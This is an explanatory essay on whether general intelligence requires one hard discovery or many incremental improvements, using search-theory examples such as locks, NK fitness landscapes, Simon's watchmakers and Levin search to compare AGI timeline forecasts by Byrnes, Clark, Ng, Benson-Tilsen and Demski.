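# Is General Intelligence One Hard Discovery or Many Small Improvements? What Each View Implies for AI Timelines

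## Two views of what general intelligence is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Researchers disagree about what is still needed to build one. Some think that general intelligence depends on one method, or a very few, and that most of the benefit will appear only after somebody finds it (the single-discovery view). Others expect people to reach AGI through many improvements, each useful by itself and built on the last (the accumulation view). The disagreement is partly about engineering and partly about what intelligence is, and it affects how to forecast AGI.

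An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure that a computer can carry out. In training, an algorithm goes through many examples and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside an AI system, called its parameters, to improve the system's output. Compute is the amount of calculation that training or running a system takes. Developers can often reach the same abilities with less compute by improving their algorithms, data and training techniques. These gains are usually called algorithmic progress, the term used in *AI software progress*, a running record of them kept by the research institute Epoch AI. A large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. Its developers then train it further on human ratings of its answers and on problems whose solutions a program can check. A paradigm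 is a family of AI systems that share one basic method. The dominant paradigm is the LLM built on the transformer, a network design from 2017, and much of the debate is about whether something else has to replace it.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, holds a strong form of the single-discovery view. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that LLMs lack, and that they work around its absence with huge amounts of compute and engineering.

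Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks the same engineering is the main route to progress. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) asks whether AI research is more like discovering general relativity or building with Lego, and mostly favors the Lego comparison. He grants that a new idea occasionally changes the field, as with the transformer and the mixture-of-experts model, which runs only part of its network on each input. But most of the time, researchers take a system that works, enlarge some part of it, fix what breaks, and enlarge it again.

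*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) traces earlier versions of this disagreement through psychology and computer science. In one view, the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs. Marvin Minsky was its best-known advocate in AI, and many early researchers expected to solve intelligence by writing human skills as rules and storing human knowledge in databases. In the other view, the mind is a general ability to learn. Alan Turing guessed in 1950 that a child's brain has "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets." Chollet thinks both views are probably wrong about people, and defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

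These pictures correspond only loosely to the two views. A general learner might itself need a hundred separate inventions, which engineers could find one at a time, so somebody can agree with Turing about what a mind is and with Clark about how people will build one.

Which view a forecaster holds changes what counts as evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. By Clark's account, the figure was about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. On the accumulation view, these numbers roughly measure progress towards general intelligence, so a forecaster can extrapolate the trend and argue about when it will change. On the single-discovery view, they measure how far one paradigm has gone.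 The missing method could be found next year or long after that paradigm has stopped improving, so the forecaster has to estimate the chance of a discovery whose difficulty nobody knows.

### Length, searching and half-right versions

People who describe general intelligence as "one compact method" or "many improvements" confuse three questions: how short a description of the finished design would be, how much searching it takes to find the design, and whether partly correct versions already work. A simple design could be hard to find, so the fact that nobody has found it yet doesn't show that it is complicated. A simple design could also arrive gradually if partly correct versions work.

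A ten-digit lock code is short to write down but can be hard to find. There are ten billion possible codes, and if the lock gives no feedback until all ten digits are right, a thief will need about five billion attempts on average. If the lock is worn and each dial clicks when it reaches its correct digit, the thief can set the dials one by one and open the lock in at most a hundred attempts. The code is as long as before, but the work has shrunk at least fifty-million-fold because the thief can now tell when part of the answer is correct. This kind of signal is called partial credit, meaning a measurable gain from a design that is only partly right.

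A long design can be found for the same reason. The human genome holds a few billion bits of information, and *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* roughly estimates that the brain's design reflects hundreds of millions of optimised decisions. Nobody could guess such a design in one go, but evolution could build it gradually because animals with slightly better brains could leave more offspring long before any of them could do algebra.

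Other designs can be described briefly but are still discovered late. Byrnes gives the example of causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations. Researchers were confused about it for decades until Judea Pearl and others supplied a simple framework. Byrnes also mentions wheels on suitcases, an idea that takes one line to describe and an afternoon to test, so a vast number of candidates can hardly explain why people took so long to find it. How long a search takes also depends on how many people are looking and whether they think there is anything to find.

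LLMs show another combination, a simple design that took a long time to find but whose early versions already worked to some extent. A commenter replying to *Foom & Doom 1* observed that modern LLMs also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could convey, yet took many years of research and development to reach. Abram Demski, an AI researcher, roughly grades the writing of GPT-1, from June 2018, at elementary-school level and that of GPT-4, from March 2023, at undergraduate level.

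This matters for Byrnes's position because a compact core alone would not make AGI arrive suddenly. Half-finished versions of the core would also have to be nearly useless, or at least no better than the LLMs already on sale. Byrnes argues for that separately, and it seems to me more contestable than the claim that a compact core exists.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen takes a position between the two views in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Demski. He argues that a very strong mind needs "a bunch of algorithmic ideas", that evolution found them through an extremely rich search, and that people have only a few of them so far. On this account, there is no single secret, but the successes of LLMs are still weak evidence that AGI is near. Demski replies that researchers can keep trying after each failure, so they can deal with the missing ideas one at a time. LLMs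 might also become good enough at research to take it over before people have found all the ideas.

### A short recipe and a very large result

Current AI fits neither view neatly. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a 200-line program that trains and runs a small language model of the GPT type. In *microgpt*, he describes it as the full algorithmic content of the method and says "Everything else is just efficiency." At a generous 50 characters a line, the program is about 80,000 bits long. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters. At 16 bits each, they take up 2.8 trillion bits, about 35 million times as much as the program. Training produced the values of these parameters from text, without anyone writing them by hand.

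A language model can look like a compact method or an immense store of particular knowledge, depending on whether we examine its training recipe or the trained model. The genome is far longer than Karpathy's program and far shorter than GPT-3.

The word "efficiency" also covers a lot of work. A plain 200-line script could not train a leading model in a useful amount of time, and the leading laboratories do much more than run the recipe at scale. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, the machine-learning researcher and educator Andrew Ng (2025) describes how researchers search for or generate data on one specialised subject after another, then clean and rephrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, developers may build many simulated environments for it to practise in. Ng calls this process piecemeal and says that people generalise more widely from far less text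 and practice.

### Where AI stands in December 2026

AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks on their own, now often finish software work that would take a skilled person a day or more. Clark reports that the best score on SWE-Bench, a test of real programming problems, rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9% by spring 2026. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and has solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Even the strongest models still have uneven abilities. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped Epoch AI's general index of capabilities and led in mathematics, but not in software engineering.

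Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition, and there is no agreed one (*Pathways to AGI*, 2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has speculated that some models have already reached a kind of AGI, pointing to Claude's ability to code about as well as the company's top engineers. Expert surveys often set a broader test, asking about machines that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person (*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, 2026). *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) divides intelligence into ten domains, following a standard theory from psychology, and scores AI systems on each. GPT-4 got 27% overall and GPT-5 got 57%, with long-term memory a serious weakness. Those scores predate the 2026 models. Byrnes's test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in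 revenue with no human help.

An AI that excels at mathematics and programming would meet some of these definitions much sooner than others. Computers can often check answers in both fields, and Clark acknowledges that the two may be unusually suited to AI for reasons like this.

### Neither view means "soon" or "late"

Neither view of general intelligence commits its holders to a particular timeline. Plenty of people who believe in accumulation expect AGI soon, since the improvements keep coming, and plenty who believe a discovery is missing expect it late. But Clark and Ng both think progress comes piece by piece, and they differ over how much work remains and how fast it will go. Clark puts the chance that AI will be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more, though this milestone in AI research need not coincide with AGI. Ng concludes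 that AGI is more than a few years away and that "many more years of hard work" lie ahead.

The other camp is just as divided. Byrnes tentatively guesses that the new paradigm will arrive in "probably 5 to 25 years". Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* argues that even someone who thinks AGI needs an advance as large as the LLM, or as deep learning, should allow a 25% chance of one within three to five years. That estimate is based on the spacing of past advances, which is weak evidence, but it is enough to show that "LLMs will never get there" doesn't imply AGI is far off.

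Demski's forecasts show how unsettled the question is. After talking with Benson-Tilsen, Demski gives a median estimate of decades until superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, but the estimate drops to single-digit years after Demski talks with people who expect fast progress.

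## When a search rewards partial progress

These forecasts differ so much partly because forecasters make different guesses about how much guidance researchers will get along the way. AI research is a kind of search in which people try a candidate design, score it, and use the score to choose the next candidate. The search space is all the designs they could try. Evolution is also a search, with mutations as the candidates and the number of surviving offspring as the score. How much partial credit speeds up a search depends on how the credit is given.

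### One lock, three kinds of feedback

A lock with 100 two-way switches that opens at only one setting has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If the only feedback is whether the lock opens, a setting with 99 correct switches looks the same as one with 50, and each failed try rules out only one setting. Trying every setting at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

If a display now shows how many switches are right, the searcher can use local search, or hill climbing. The searcher flips a random switch, keeps the change if the number goes up, undoes it if not, and repeats. About 50 switches start out wrong, so about half of all flips help at first, and the first gain takes about two tries on average. When only one switch is still wrong, one flip in 100 helps, so the last gain takes an average of 100 tries. The average waits add up to 100 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50),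 or about 450 tries.

Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, proved that this figure is correct to within about half a try. Their proof covers any score that rises whenever the searcher corrects a switch, even if some switches add a lot and others very little, because the searcher only needs to know whether a change raised the score. Even when the search is working properly, progress slows sharply, and the last ten switches take about 290 of the 450 tries.

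In a third version, the switches form ten blocks of ten, and each block has a light that comes on when all ten of its switches are right. Each block has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 settings, so working through the blocks one at a time takes at most 10,240 tries. A searcher who tests all ten blocks at once needs at most 1,024.

Search time depends heavily on the size of the blocks. Five blocks of 20 switches take up to 5.2 million tries, one block at a time, and two blocks of 50 take up to 2.3 × 10¹⁵. A single block can also take up most of a search that is otherwise easy. If 80 switches each show up on the counter and the other 20 register only when all of them are right, hill climbing sets the 80 in about 430 tries, but the last 20 can take a million. Most of the switches in this search are set gradually, but most of the time can go to one discovery. AGI research could also consist mostly of small improvements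 and still spend most of its time on one hard discovery.

*When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* describes an experiment with a block lock of this kind. The researchers expected a genetic algorithm to do best. It keeps a population of candidates and splices parts of the good ones together, so it could in principle combine finished blocks from several candidates. But it needed about 61,000 tries on average, against about 6,200 for a hill climber that flipped one random bit at a time and kept any change that didn't lower the score. The genetic algorithm suffered from "hitchhiking", in which wrong settings spread through the population along with the finished blocks beside them.

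A search also gets easier if many settings open the lock. Doerr and Kelley (2024) derived an exact formula for the search time when a lock gives no partial credit but accepts near misses, in *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem*. If any setting with at least 90 of the 100 switches right opens it, a searcher who wanders at random needs about 9 × 10¹⁶ tries. At a billion tries a second, that takes about three years instead of trillions of years. People could therefore find a general learning method much sooner if it works in many variants than if every detail has to be right.

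### Peaks, plateaus and rugged landscapes

Researchers often picture a search space as a landscape in which each point is a design, its height is the score, and neighbouring points differ by one small change. A hill climber moves uphill until no neighbouring point is higher. It has then reached a local optimum, but there may be much higher peaks elsewhere. On a plateau, neighbouring points are equally high, so the score gives no direction. The lock that signals only full success is an enormous plateau with a single spike.

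Local optima appear when the parts of a design make conflicting demands. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, use as one example the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Sometimes every swap of two cities makes a route longer, even though a quite different route would be shorter.

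The NK model lets researchers adjust the amount of conflict. A design has N parts, each in one of two states. Each part's contribution to the score depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. The modeller draws a random contribution between 0 and 1 for every combination of those K + 1 states, and the design's score is the average contribution of its N parts.

When K is 0, each part has a better state regardless of the others, so there is one peak and hill climbing always reaches it, as on the lock with the counter. When K is N − 1, changing any part redraws every part's contribution, so knowing a design's score doesn't help predict the scores of its neighbours. A design is a local optimum if it scores higher than all N neighbours, which has a chance of 1 in N + 1. There are therefore 2ᴺ/(N + 1) local optima on average, or about 10²⁸ for a design with 100 parts.

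Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, simulated the cases in between. For designs with 16 parts, they found these averages:

| K | Local optima | Improvements before the climb ends | Score reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8.6 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 26 | 8.1 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 184 | 6.6 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1,109 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| 15 | 4,370 | 3.3 | 0.65 |

A little interaction between the parts helps, since climbs end slightly higher at K = 4 than at K = 0. As K rises further, climbs get shorter and end lower. Adding parts doesn't by itself lower the result. With K at 2, climbs reached about 0.7 whether the design had 8 parts or 96. But with 96 parts that all affected one another, they stopped at 0.58, not far above the 0.5 of a random design. Kauffman and Weinberger call this decline a complexity catastrophe.

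Searchers can escape a local optimum by accepting worse designs for a while, making several changes at once, or starting again somewhere else. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* (Chen and Tang, 2025) proves how hard this can be near the maximum for large designs in which each part interacts with a fixed share of the others. Such landscapes have a huge number of nearly optimal designs, many of which differ from one another in about half their parts. But no path of small changes connects these designs while staying close to the maximum. Lower down, such paths exist if each part interacts with a small enough share of the others.

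If AI designs were like this, a highly refined paradigm might have no gradual route to a better one, and researchers would have to accept worse results while they switched. It is unclear how far the comparison holds, because the NK model assigns interactions at random, while engineers try to build components that work independently, partly so that they can improve one without breaking the rest.

### Two watchmakers

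In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon explained the value of working parts with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds sub-assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. Each sub-assembly holds together once complete, so when the phone rings, Hora loses only the work on the one he is assembling.

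Suppose there is a 1% chance of an interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. By Simon's figures, Tempus completes only 44 watches in every million attempts. Hora has to make 111 sub-assemblies for each watch, but completes nine out of ten of the sub-assemblies he starts. Tempus also loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, while Hora loses about five. Simon multiplies these ratios and concludes that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch.

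This shortcut overstates the gap somewhat. An exact count gives about 2.3 million part placements per watch for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio of about 2,000. Simon warned against taking the number seriously because the assumptions are unrealistic. The ratio also depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one interruption per 1,000 parts instead of one per 100, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora.

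Simon also applies the story to problem solving. A partial result that people can recognise as progress is like a stable sub-assembly, because they can keep it and build on it. (The lock with clicking dials in the previous section is a version of the faulty safe in the same paper.) In AI research, a stable sub-assembly might be a technique that other laboratories adopt, or a product that earns enough to pay for the next one. A research programme that produces nothing useful for 20 years is more like one of Tempus's watches, because it has to survive every change of funding and staff in that time.

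Rosa and Feyereisl (2016), in *A Framework for Searching for General Artificial Intelligence*, make the same argument about teaching an AI system. They compare the system to a newborn who has to get to an airport. The child has almost no chance of finding the right actions by trial and error, but can get there after learning to crawl, walk and open doors. They write that a system may not find a solution in a reasonable time if the solution is too far from what it can already do.

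The argument depends on the sub-assemblies being useful on their own. Some researchers expect the parts of a mind to do little until they work together, an idea known as cognitive synergy. In that case, AGI could have many parts and still, like Tempus's watch, be of little use until it is finished.

### Searching through every program

A short answer can make a search easier even when there are no sub-assemblies and no partial credit. The computer scientist Leonid Levin (not the Levin who worked with Kauffman) found a method that works for any problem whose solutions are quick to check. It runs all possible programs in parallel, gives shorter programs more time, and checks their outputs. A program L bits long gets about 1 in 2ᴸ of the total running time, so if it solves the problem in T steps, the whole search takes at most about 2ᴸ × T steps.

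Computer scientists call this universal search optimal because it is slower than the best program for the problem only by a constant factor. The factor depends on the length of that program, not on the size of the problem, but Achille and Soatto (2025) write in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* that it can be "astronomically large". A 20-bit program multiplies the time by about a million. A 100-bit program multiplies it by 1.3 × 10³⁰, the number of settings on the lock. Karpathy's 200-line language model comes to about 80,000 bits, for which the factor has more than 24,000 digits. Compressing the program to a quarter of its length would still leave a factor with more than 6,000 digits. So even a core of intelligence short enough to fit on a few pages could be practically impossible for a blind search to find.

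Cleverer blind searches still have this problem. *The program is still there* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, if a search is guided only by how well each candidate program reproduces a given sequence, the work it needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the length of the shortest correct program. This result covers evolutionary methods as well as Levin's. It is consistent with the 450-try lock, because in the worst case the score gives no useful direction. A search can also work out part of the program without using the score, but the paper shows that it then avoids the exponential growth only if there are some programs it can't find.

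When people search for a program, they ignore nearly all the possibilities and try the few that resemble things they understand. Achille and Soatto proved that the greatest possible speed-up from past experience depends on how much information that experience shares with the solution. Each shared bit can halve the search. If existing knowledge supplies 70 bits of a 100-bit answer, 2³⁰ possibilities remain, or about a billion.

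Levin tree search, a related method, shows how much good guidance can help a search. It explores sequences of steps using a model that estimates how promising each next step is. *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving* (2026) defines the cost of a path as its length divided by the probability the model gives it. For a 20-step solution with ten options at each step, the cost is 2 × 10²¹ if the model gives every option a 10% chance. The cost drops to about 21 million if the model gives each correct step a 50% chance, and to about 165 at 90%.

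Sometimes people need to pose a problem differently to solve it. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (Roitblat, 2025) gives the example of trying to cover a chessboard with 31 dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed, leaving 62 squares. Trying arrangements one by one could take millions of attempts, none of which brings the answer visibly closer. But each domino covers one square of each colour, and the missing corners have the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. Roitblat compares such insights to finding the light switch instead of groping for a diamond in a dark room, a metaphor from a 1990 paper by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon. He thinks AGI will need discoveries of this sort and that they are very difficult to predict.

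Even if general intelligence depends on one missing method, researchers might get closer to finding it without their progress showing in test scores, because what they learn elsewhere makes the right idea easier to think of. The discovery can become easier for years without anyone being able to measure the change.

### Telling which kind of search it is

Researchers can get some evidence about the whole landscape from the designs they have already tried. They can test whether improvements add up. If one change gains three points, another gains two, and together they gain five, the parts interact little and K is probably low. If each change helps only when the other is present, the landscape is more rugged. Researchers can also start from very different designs and see whether the climbs end on the same peak, as they would on a smooth landscape, or on different peaks, as they would on a rugged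 one.

How quickly improvements run out is another clue. In the NK model with K at 0, each step uses up one helpful change, so a climber that starts with 50 helpful changes out of 100 still has 40 after ten steps. Kauffman and Weinberger report that with K at its maximum, the fraction of helpful changes halves at every step. After ten steps, only about one change in 2,000 would help, so a climber with only 100 possible changes would almost certainly have stopped already.

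Kauffman and Weinberger applied this kind of evidence to the immune system, where antibodies get better at binding a target through a series of mutations. Biologists had observed about six to eight mutational steps before an antibody matured. The model's climbs were that short only when K was about 40, meaning that the contribution of each position in the relevant part of the antibody depends on about 40 other positions. The estimate assumes that the NK model describes antibodies fairly well, but it shows that we can learn about a landscape from the length of a climb.

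In AI, each of these measurements can take a lot of compute. AI agents already hill-climb by proposing changes to programs and keeping those that score better, but *BRAPO* (2026) points out that when the program trains a model, each score takes a training run. Researchers may therefore have only a few dozen scores from which to judge a very large landscape.

The score may also be a poor guide. Roitblat argues that nobody has a quantitative measure of how close AI is to general intelligence, and that passing a test doesn't show whether a system used a general method or one that works only on that test. A rising benchmark score shows that partial progress is rewarded on whatever the benchmark measures, but even the highest score might not mean general intelligence.

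A long plateau is even harder to interpret. Suppose the score on a 100-switch lock stops rising and 1,000 more tries bring no gain. If the display counts every switch and hill climbing has one left to fix, the chance of so many failures is about 4 in 100,000, so the searcher can rule that out. But 1,000 failures are almost certain whether the remaining block has 20 switches or 50, so the searcher can't yet tell which it is. At a thousand tries a second, the 20-switch block takes up to about 17 minutes and the 50-switch block up to about 36,000 years.

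The plateau could also be a local optimum, or the score could have reached its ceiling while the designs kept improving. A harder test would show whether the score has reached its ceiling. To check for a local optimum, the searcher can change several parts at once. With 100 switches there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, few enough to try them all. But there are about 17 trillion groups of ten, so if the nearest better design is ten changes away, the searcher will need some idea of where to look.

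## The argument for one compact method still to be found

Byrnes thinks AI research is focused on the wrong kind of design, and that a much better one exists that small changes to LLMs won't lead to. His argument in *Foom & Doom 1* starts by comparing AI with people.

People can found companies, invent sciences and go to the Moon without help from anything smarter than themselves. In 2025, AI could do only parts of such projects. If people had the same limits, Byrnes writes, angels would have to keep stepping in to assign tasks and put the project back on track. He expects LLMs to keep needing this kind of help however much their developers enlarge them, train them or equip them with tools. Human brains don't need it, so some algorithm can carry out whole projects, and if LLMs can't, that algorithm must be of a different kind. Byrnes thinks that the human cortex runs it and that it is fairly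 simple, since the brain's design has to fit in the genome.

The missing algorithm would be a way of learning, not a collection of skills. People can learn to operate a new kind of remote-controlled robot within hours, without anyone running a research project first. Byrnes expects AGI to work the same way, so that a single algorithm could learn robotics or industrial design without engineers or other AIs adapting it to the job.

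The weakest step is the claim that LLMs will never be able to do what people do. Byrnes presents it as a belief and says he won't argue for it in the essay. Without that claim, the comparison with people shows that at least one algorithm can do these things, but not that LLMs can't.

By December 2026, no AI was known to have built a billion-dollar company without human help, so Byrnes's literal premise still holds, though hardly any individual person would pass that test either. Byrnes also predicted that LLMs would remain research aids in the same class as PyTorch, a library of programming tools, and would not become autonomous researchers. That prediction has held up less well, because the coding and mathematics that AI now does go well beyond that role. People still choose most of the problems and organise the work, but they step in less often.

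### "Somebody would have found it by now"

One objection is that a method like this would be worth a fortune and thousands of well-funded researchers work on AI, so if it existed, surely somebody would have found it already. Byrnes associates this objection with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and concedes that very profitable technologies seldom appear suddenly, long after they first became possible. But he lists exceptions besides wheeled suitcases, including the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and Bitcoin. He also includes nuclear chain reactions, with some hesitation, because nobody could have produced one before physicists understood the nucleus. AI might likewise depend on something researchers don't yet understand.

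The nuclear case is the most useful of these. Few people were trying to improve the suitcase, so the improvement's late arrival is weak evidence about a field as crowded as AI. Many able physicists were studying the atom, but they couldn't build a reactor until they had the right idea. Chemists discovered fission in December 1938, and the first reactor ran four years later.

Byrnes also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize (it was proved in November 2026 with the help of AI). A proof can be hard to find and still be short and elegant.

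The more thoroughly people have searched for a compact method, the more their failure to find one counts against its existence. Suppose somebody starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that such a method exists. If the search so far had a 30% chance of finding a method that does exist, its failure lowers the 50% to 41%. If the search had a 90% chance, its failure lowers the 50% to 9%.

Most of the money has gone into LLMs, which suggests that the search for alternatives has been fairly limited. Astral Codex Ten argues that the leading laboratories won't risk pursuing new paradigms while larger LLMs keep getting better, although they have proposals they would try if progress stalled. But Byrnes himself says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns. If the brain already proves that the method exists, those decades suggest that it is hard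 to find, which is a reason to expect it later but not to reject the single-discovery view.

### How much compute it would take

Byrnes guesses that one consumer gaming graphics card could run a human-level AGI at human speed and train it from scratch. He puts the training compute at a thousandth of what developers were using for LLMs in 2022. GPT-4, which OpenAI trained mostly in that year, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so by his estimate training the AGI would take about 2 × 10²².

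Ten leading data-centre chips, each doing about 10¹⁵ operations per second, could finish that in 23 days at full speed, close to the couple of weeks Byrnes expects on similar hardware. A gaming card doing 10¹⁴ operations per second would need more than six years. Byrnes suggests that one card might take "many months", which would require less compute or a faster card.

Byrnes's general reason is that the compute needed for a given ability depends on the learning algorithm. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network, improved along different curves as compute increased. A third kind of algorithm could follow a third curve, so we can infer little about it from the compute used to train LLMs. But that doesn't show that the new curve would be a thousand times better. That figure comes from Byrnes's opinions about which computations the brain performs,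 and he defends it outside this essay.

People replying to *Foom & Doom 1* questioned the estimate. One put the computation in a human lifetime at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times Byrnes's figure. In 2025 that much compute cost about $200,000, so many organisations could still afford it. Another argued that counting operations is misleading because a brain has a huge number of long-distance connections, and a card that calculates quickly may still move data too slowly.

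Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, expects the first working version to be much less efficient than the brain. If it needed a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime, training it would take about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, or 15 times as many as GPT-4 took. At that scale, only large companies could build it at first, even if a small group could do so later.

### What an ideal learner shows

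Mathematicians have already defined a general learner in a few lines. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff described an ideal method for predicting the next symbol in any sequence of data. The method uses every possible program that could have produced the data so far. It gives a program L bits long a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves the weight, and then combines the programs' predictions according to their weights. After 010101, the short program "keep repeating 01" outweighs longer ones that would print something else next.

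This predictor learns any pattern that a program can generate, and the program's length limits how many errors it makes. Suppose a 1,000-bit program is producing the data. The predictor gives that program a starting weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, so the probability it assigns to the data can never fall below that. Each time it gives the correct next symbol less than a 50% chance, the probability it has assigned to the whole sequence falls by more than half, so this can't happen more than 1,000 times, however long the sequence is.

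In 2000, Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action. His ideal agent, AIXI, applies that same weighting scheme to every program that could be generating its surroundings. Before each move, it works out the consequences of every course of action under all of these programs and chooses the move with the highest expected total reward. The definition fits on one line and contains nothing specific to language, vision or any other skill.

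However, no computer can run either of them. Some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general procedure can identify all of them, so a computer can't count the votes exactly. Hutter also defined a version that a computer could run in principle, because it considers only programs up to a chosen length and running time. But as in Levin's universal search, every extra bit of length doubles the work, which soon becomes impractical.

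Even the ideal version needs some prior guidance. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter later showed that a badly chosen language can leave AIXI stuck. It may assign such a high probability to disaster from trying something new that it never tries.

Solomonoff and Hutter showed that general intelligence can have a short definition, which counts against the idea that it must be a long list of skills. But their definitions assume unlimited compute. A practical learner has to find good answers while ignoring nearly all the possibilities, and their results don't establish whether a short program can do that.

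In an August 2022 interview with Lex Fridman, the programmer John Carmack guessed that AGI would take tens of thousands of lines of code, few enough for one person to write. That may well be true, but Karpathy's basic language model takes only 200 lines, so a small AGI program could just as easily be a descendant of today's LLMs as something entirely new.

### Several ideas, one after another

Benson-Tilsen expects the missing part to be a set of ideas. His July 2023 essay, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, describes a "conceptual" view on which people will make AGI by combining several significant ideas about intelligence. His examples include gradient descent (which adjusts a network's parameters during training), search and probability distributions. He uses "AGI" to mean something that could change the world as much as humanity has, by learning how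 to figure things out and using the results to build powerful technology.

Benson-Tilsen thinks these ideas come mostly from "great natural philosophers doing great natural philosophy about intelligence", and that many depend on earlier ones. Carl Shulman argues that AGI is unusually likely in this period because the compute used for AI is growing so fast. Benson-Tilsen replies that this argument works only if all the necessary inputs are growing, and that the supply of deep thinkers isn't growing nearly as fast as the supply of chips.

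In 2023 he gave AGI a 3–10% chance within about 10 to 15 years and another 40–45% over the following 45 years or so, with a median of about 2075. He put little trust in these numbers. He suggested that a proper model might start with Erlang distributions, which describe the total wait for several events that happen one after another. If each idea takes ten years on average, and people can't start on one until they have the last, the chances of having them all are:

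| Ideas still missing | Within 10 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 95% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 18% |

These figures depend heavily on whether the ideas must be found one after another. If people could look for all five at once, the chance of finding them within ten years would be about 10%, not 0.4%. So someone who agrees that five ideas are missing could still expect AGI much sooner than Benson-Tilsen does.

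In his 2025 dialogue with Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen asked how anybody could be confident that AGI was near. Demski had given it about a 60% chance by 2030, while Benson-Tilsen put the chance that the work at OpenAI and similar companies would lead to AGI by then at under 4%. He argued that a pile of steel doesn't turn into a bridge just because nothing is preventing it, and that there is no strong evidence that we already have most of the ideas AGI requires. People who don't know how many ideas are missing should spread their forecasts over a long period.

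Demski's confidence came partly from two changes in how companies train LLMs. At first, the models learned only to predict human text, so they could hardly do better than the people who wrote it. Training on human ratings raised the limit to what people can recognise as good, which is often better than what they can produce. Training on problems with checkable answers raised it again, because people no longer had to judge the answers. Demski saw no reason researchers wouldn't find more changes like these.

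Benson-Tilsen replied that a growing list of tasks isn't evidence of growing creativity. In the comments on his 2023 essay, where he writes as TsviBT, he gives the example of search engines, which let a computer produce excellent poetry after a few keystrokes. Anybody who ignored where the poems came from would have seen an enormous leap in ability.

In 2025, Demski found that when an LLM tried to prove a new theorem, it usually made a basic mistake, such as assuming what it was supposed to prove. He suspected that better training could fix this, and events since have favoured him on this point. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and computers had checked some of the proofs line by line. Benson-Tilsen could still say that proving a theorem isn't the same as having a new idea about intelligence. He thinks most people never have such an idea,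 and that automating the rest of AI research probably wouldn't even double the rate at which such ideas arrive.

### Whether half a method would work

Roitblat doubts that early versions of a missing method would be useful, so researchers might not see it coming. He argues that people still do the difficult parts of AI's work, such as choosing the problem, the training data, the network's design and the measure of success, while the machine only adjusts its parameters. A general intelligence would have to do all of this itself. Roitblat thinks this will take new insights, and that these may never reach a stage where they "partly work".

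His account of neural networks shows how this can happen. Researchers could train networks with a single layer, and they knew that networks with several layers could solve harder problems. But larger networks were no help until backpropagation gave researchers a way to train several layers, by working out how much each parameter contributed to an error.

Even so, backpropagation became well known in 1986, and deep learning took off only around 2010. The benefits of an all-or-nothing insight can still take decades to arrive.

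Roitblat also wrote in 2025 that current models couldn't solve an insight problem unless somebody had already published the answer. AI's recent mathematical proofs make that claim hard to defend. His point about who sets the problem has held up better, because people had stated these conjectures precisely long before AI solved them.

Greenblatt replied to *Foom & Doom 1* that LLMs also have a simple core and still took years to develop. He expects a new paradigm to go through the same stages. Researchers would first have a weak version, which they could make useful by combining it with LLMs or running it on far more compute. Another commenter similarly argued that the brain's learning method could consist of 20 separate innovations, each hard to find and each making an AI somewhat smarter.

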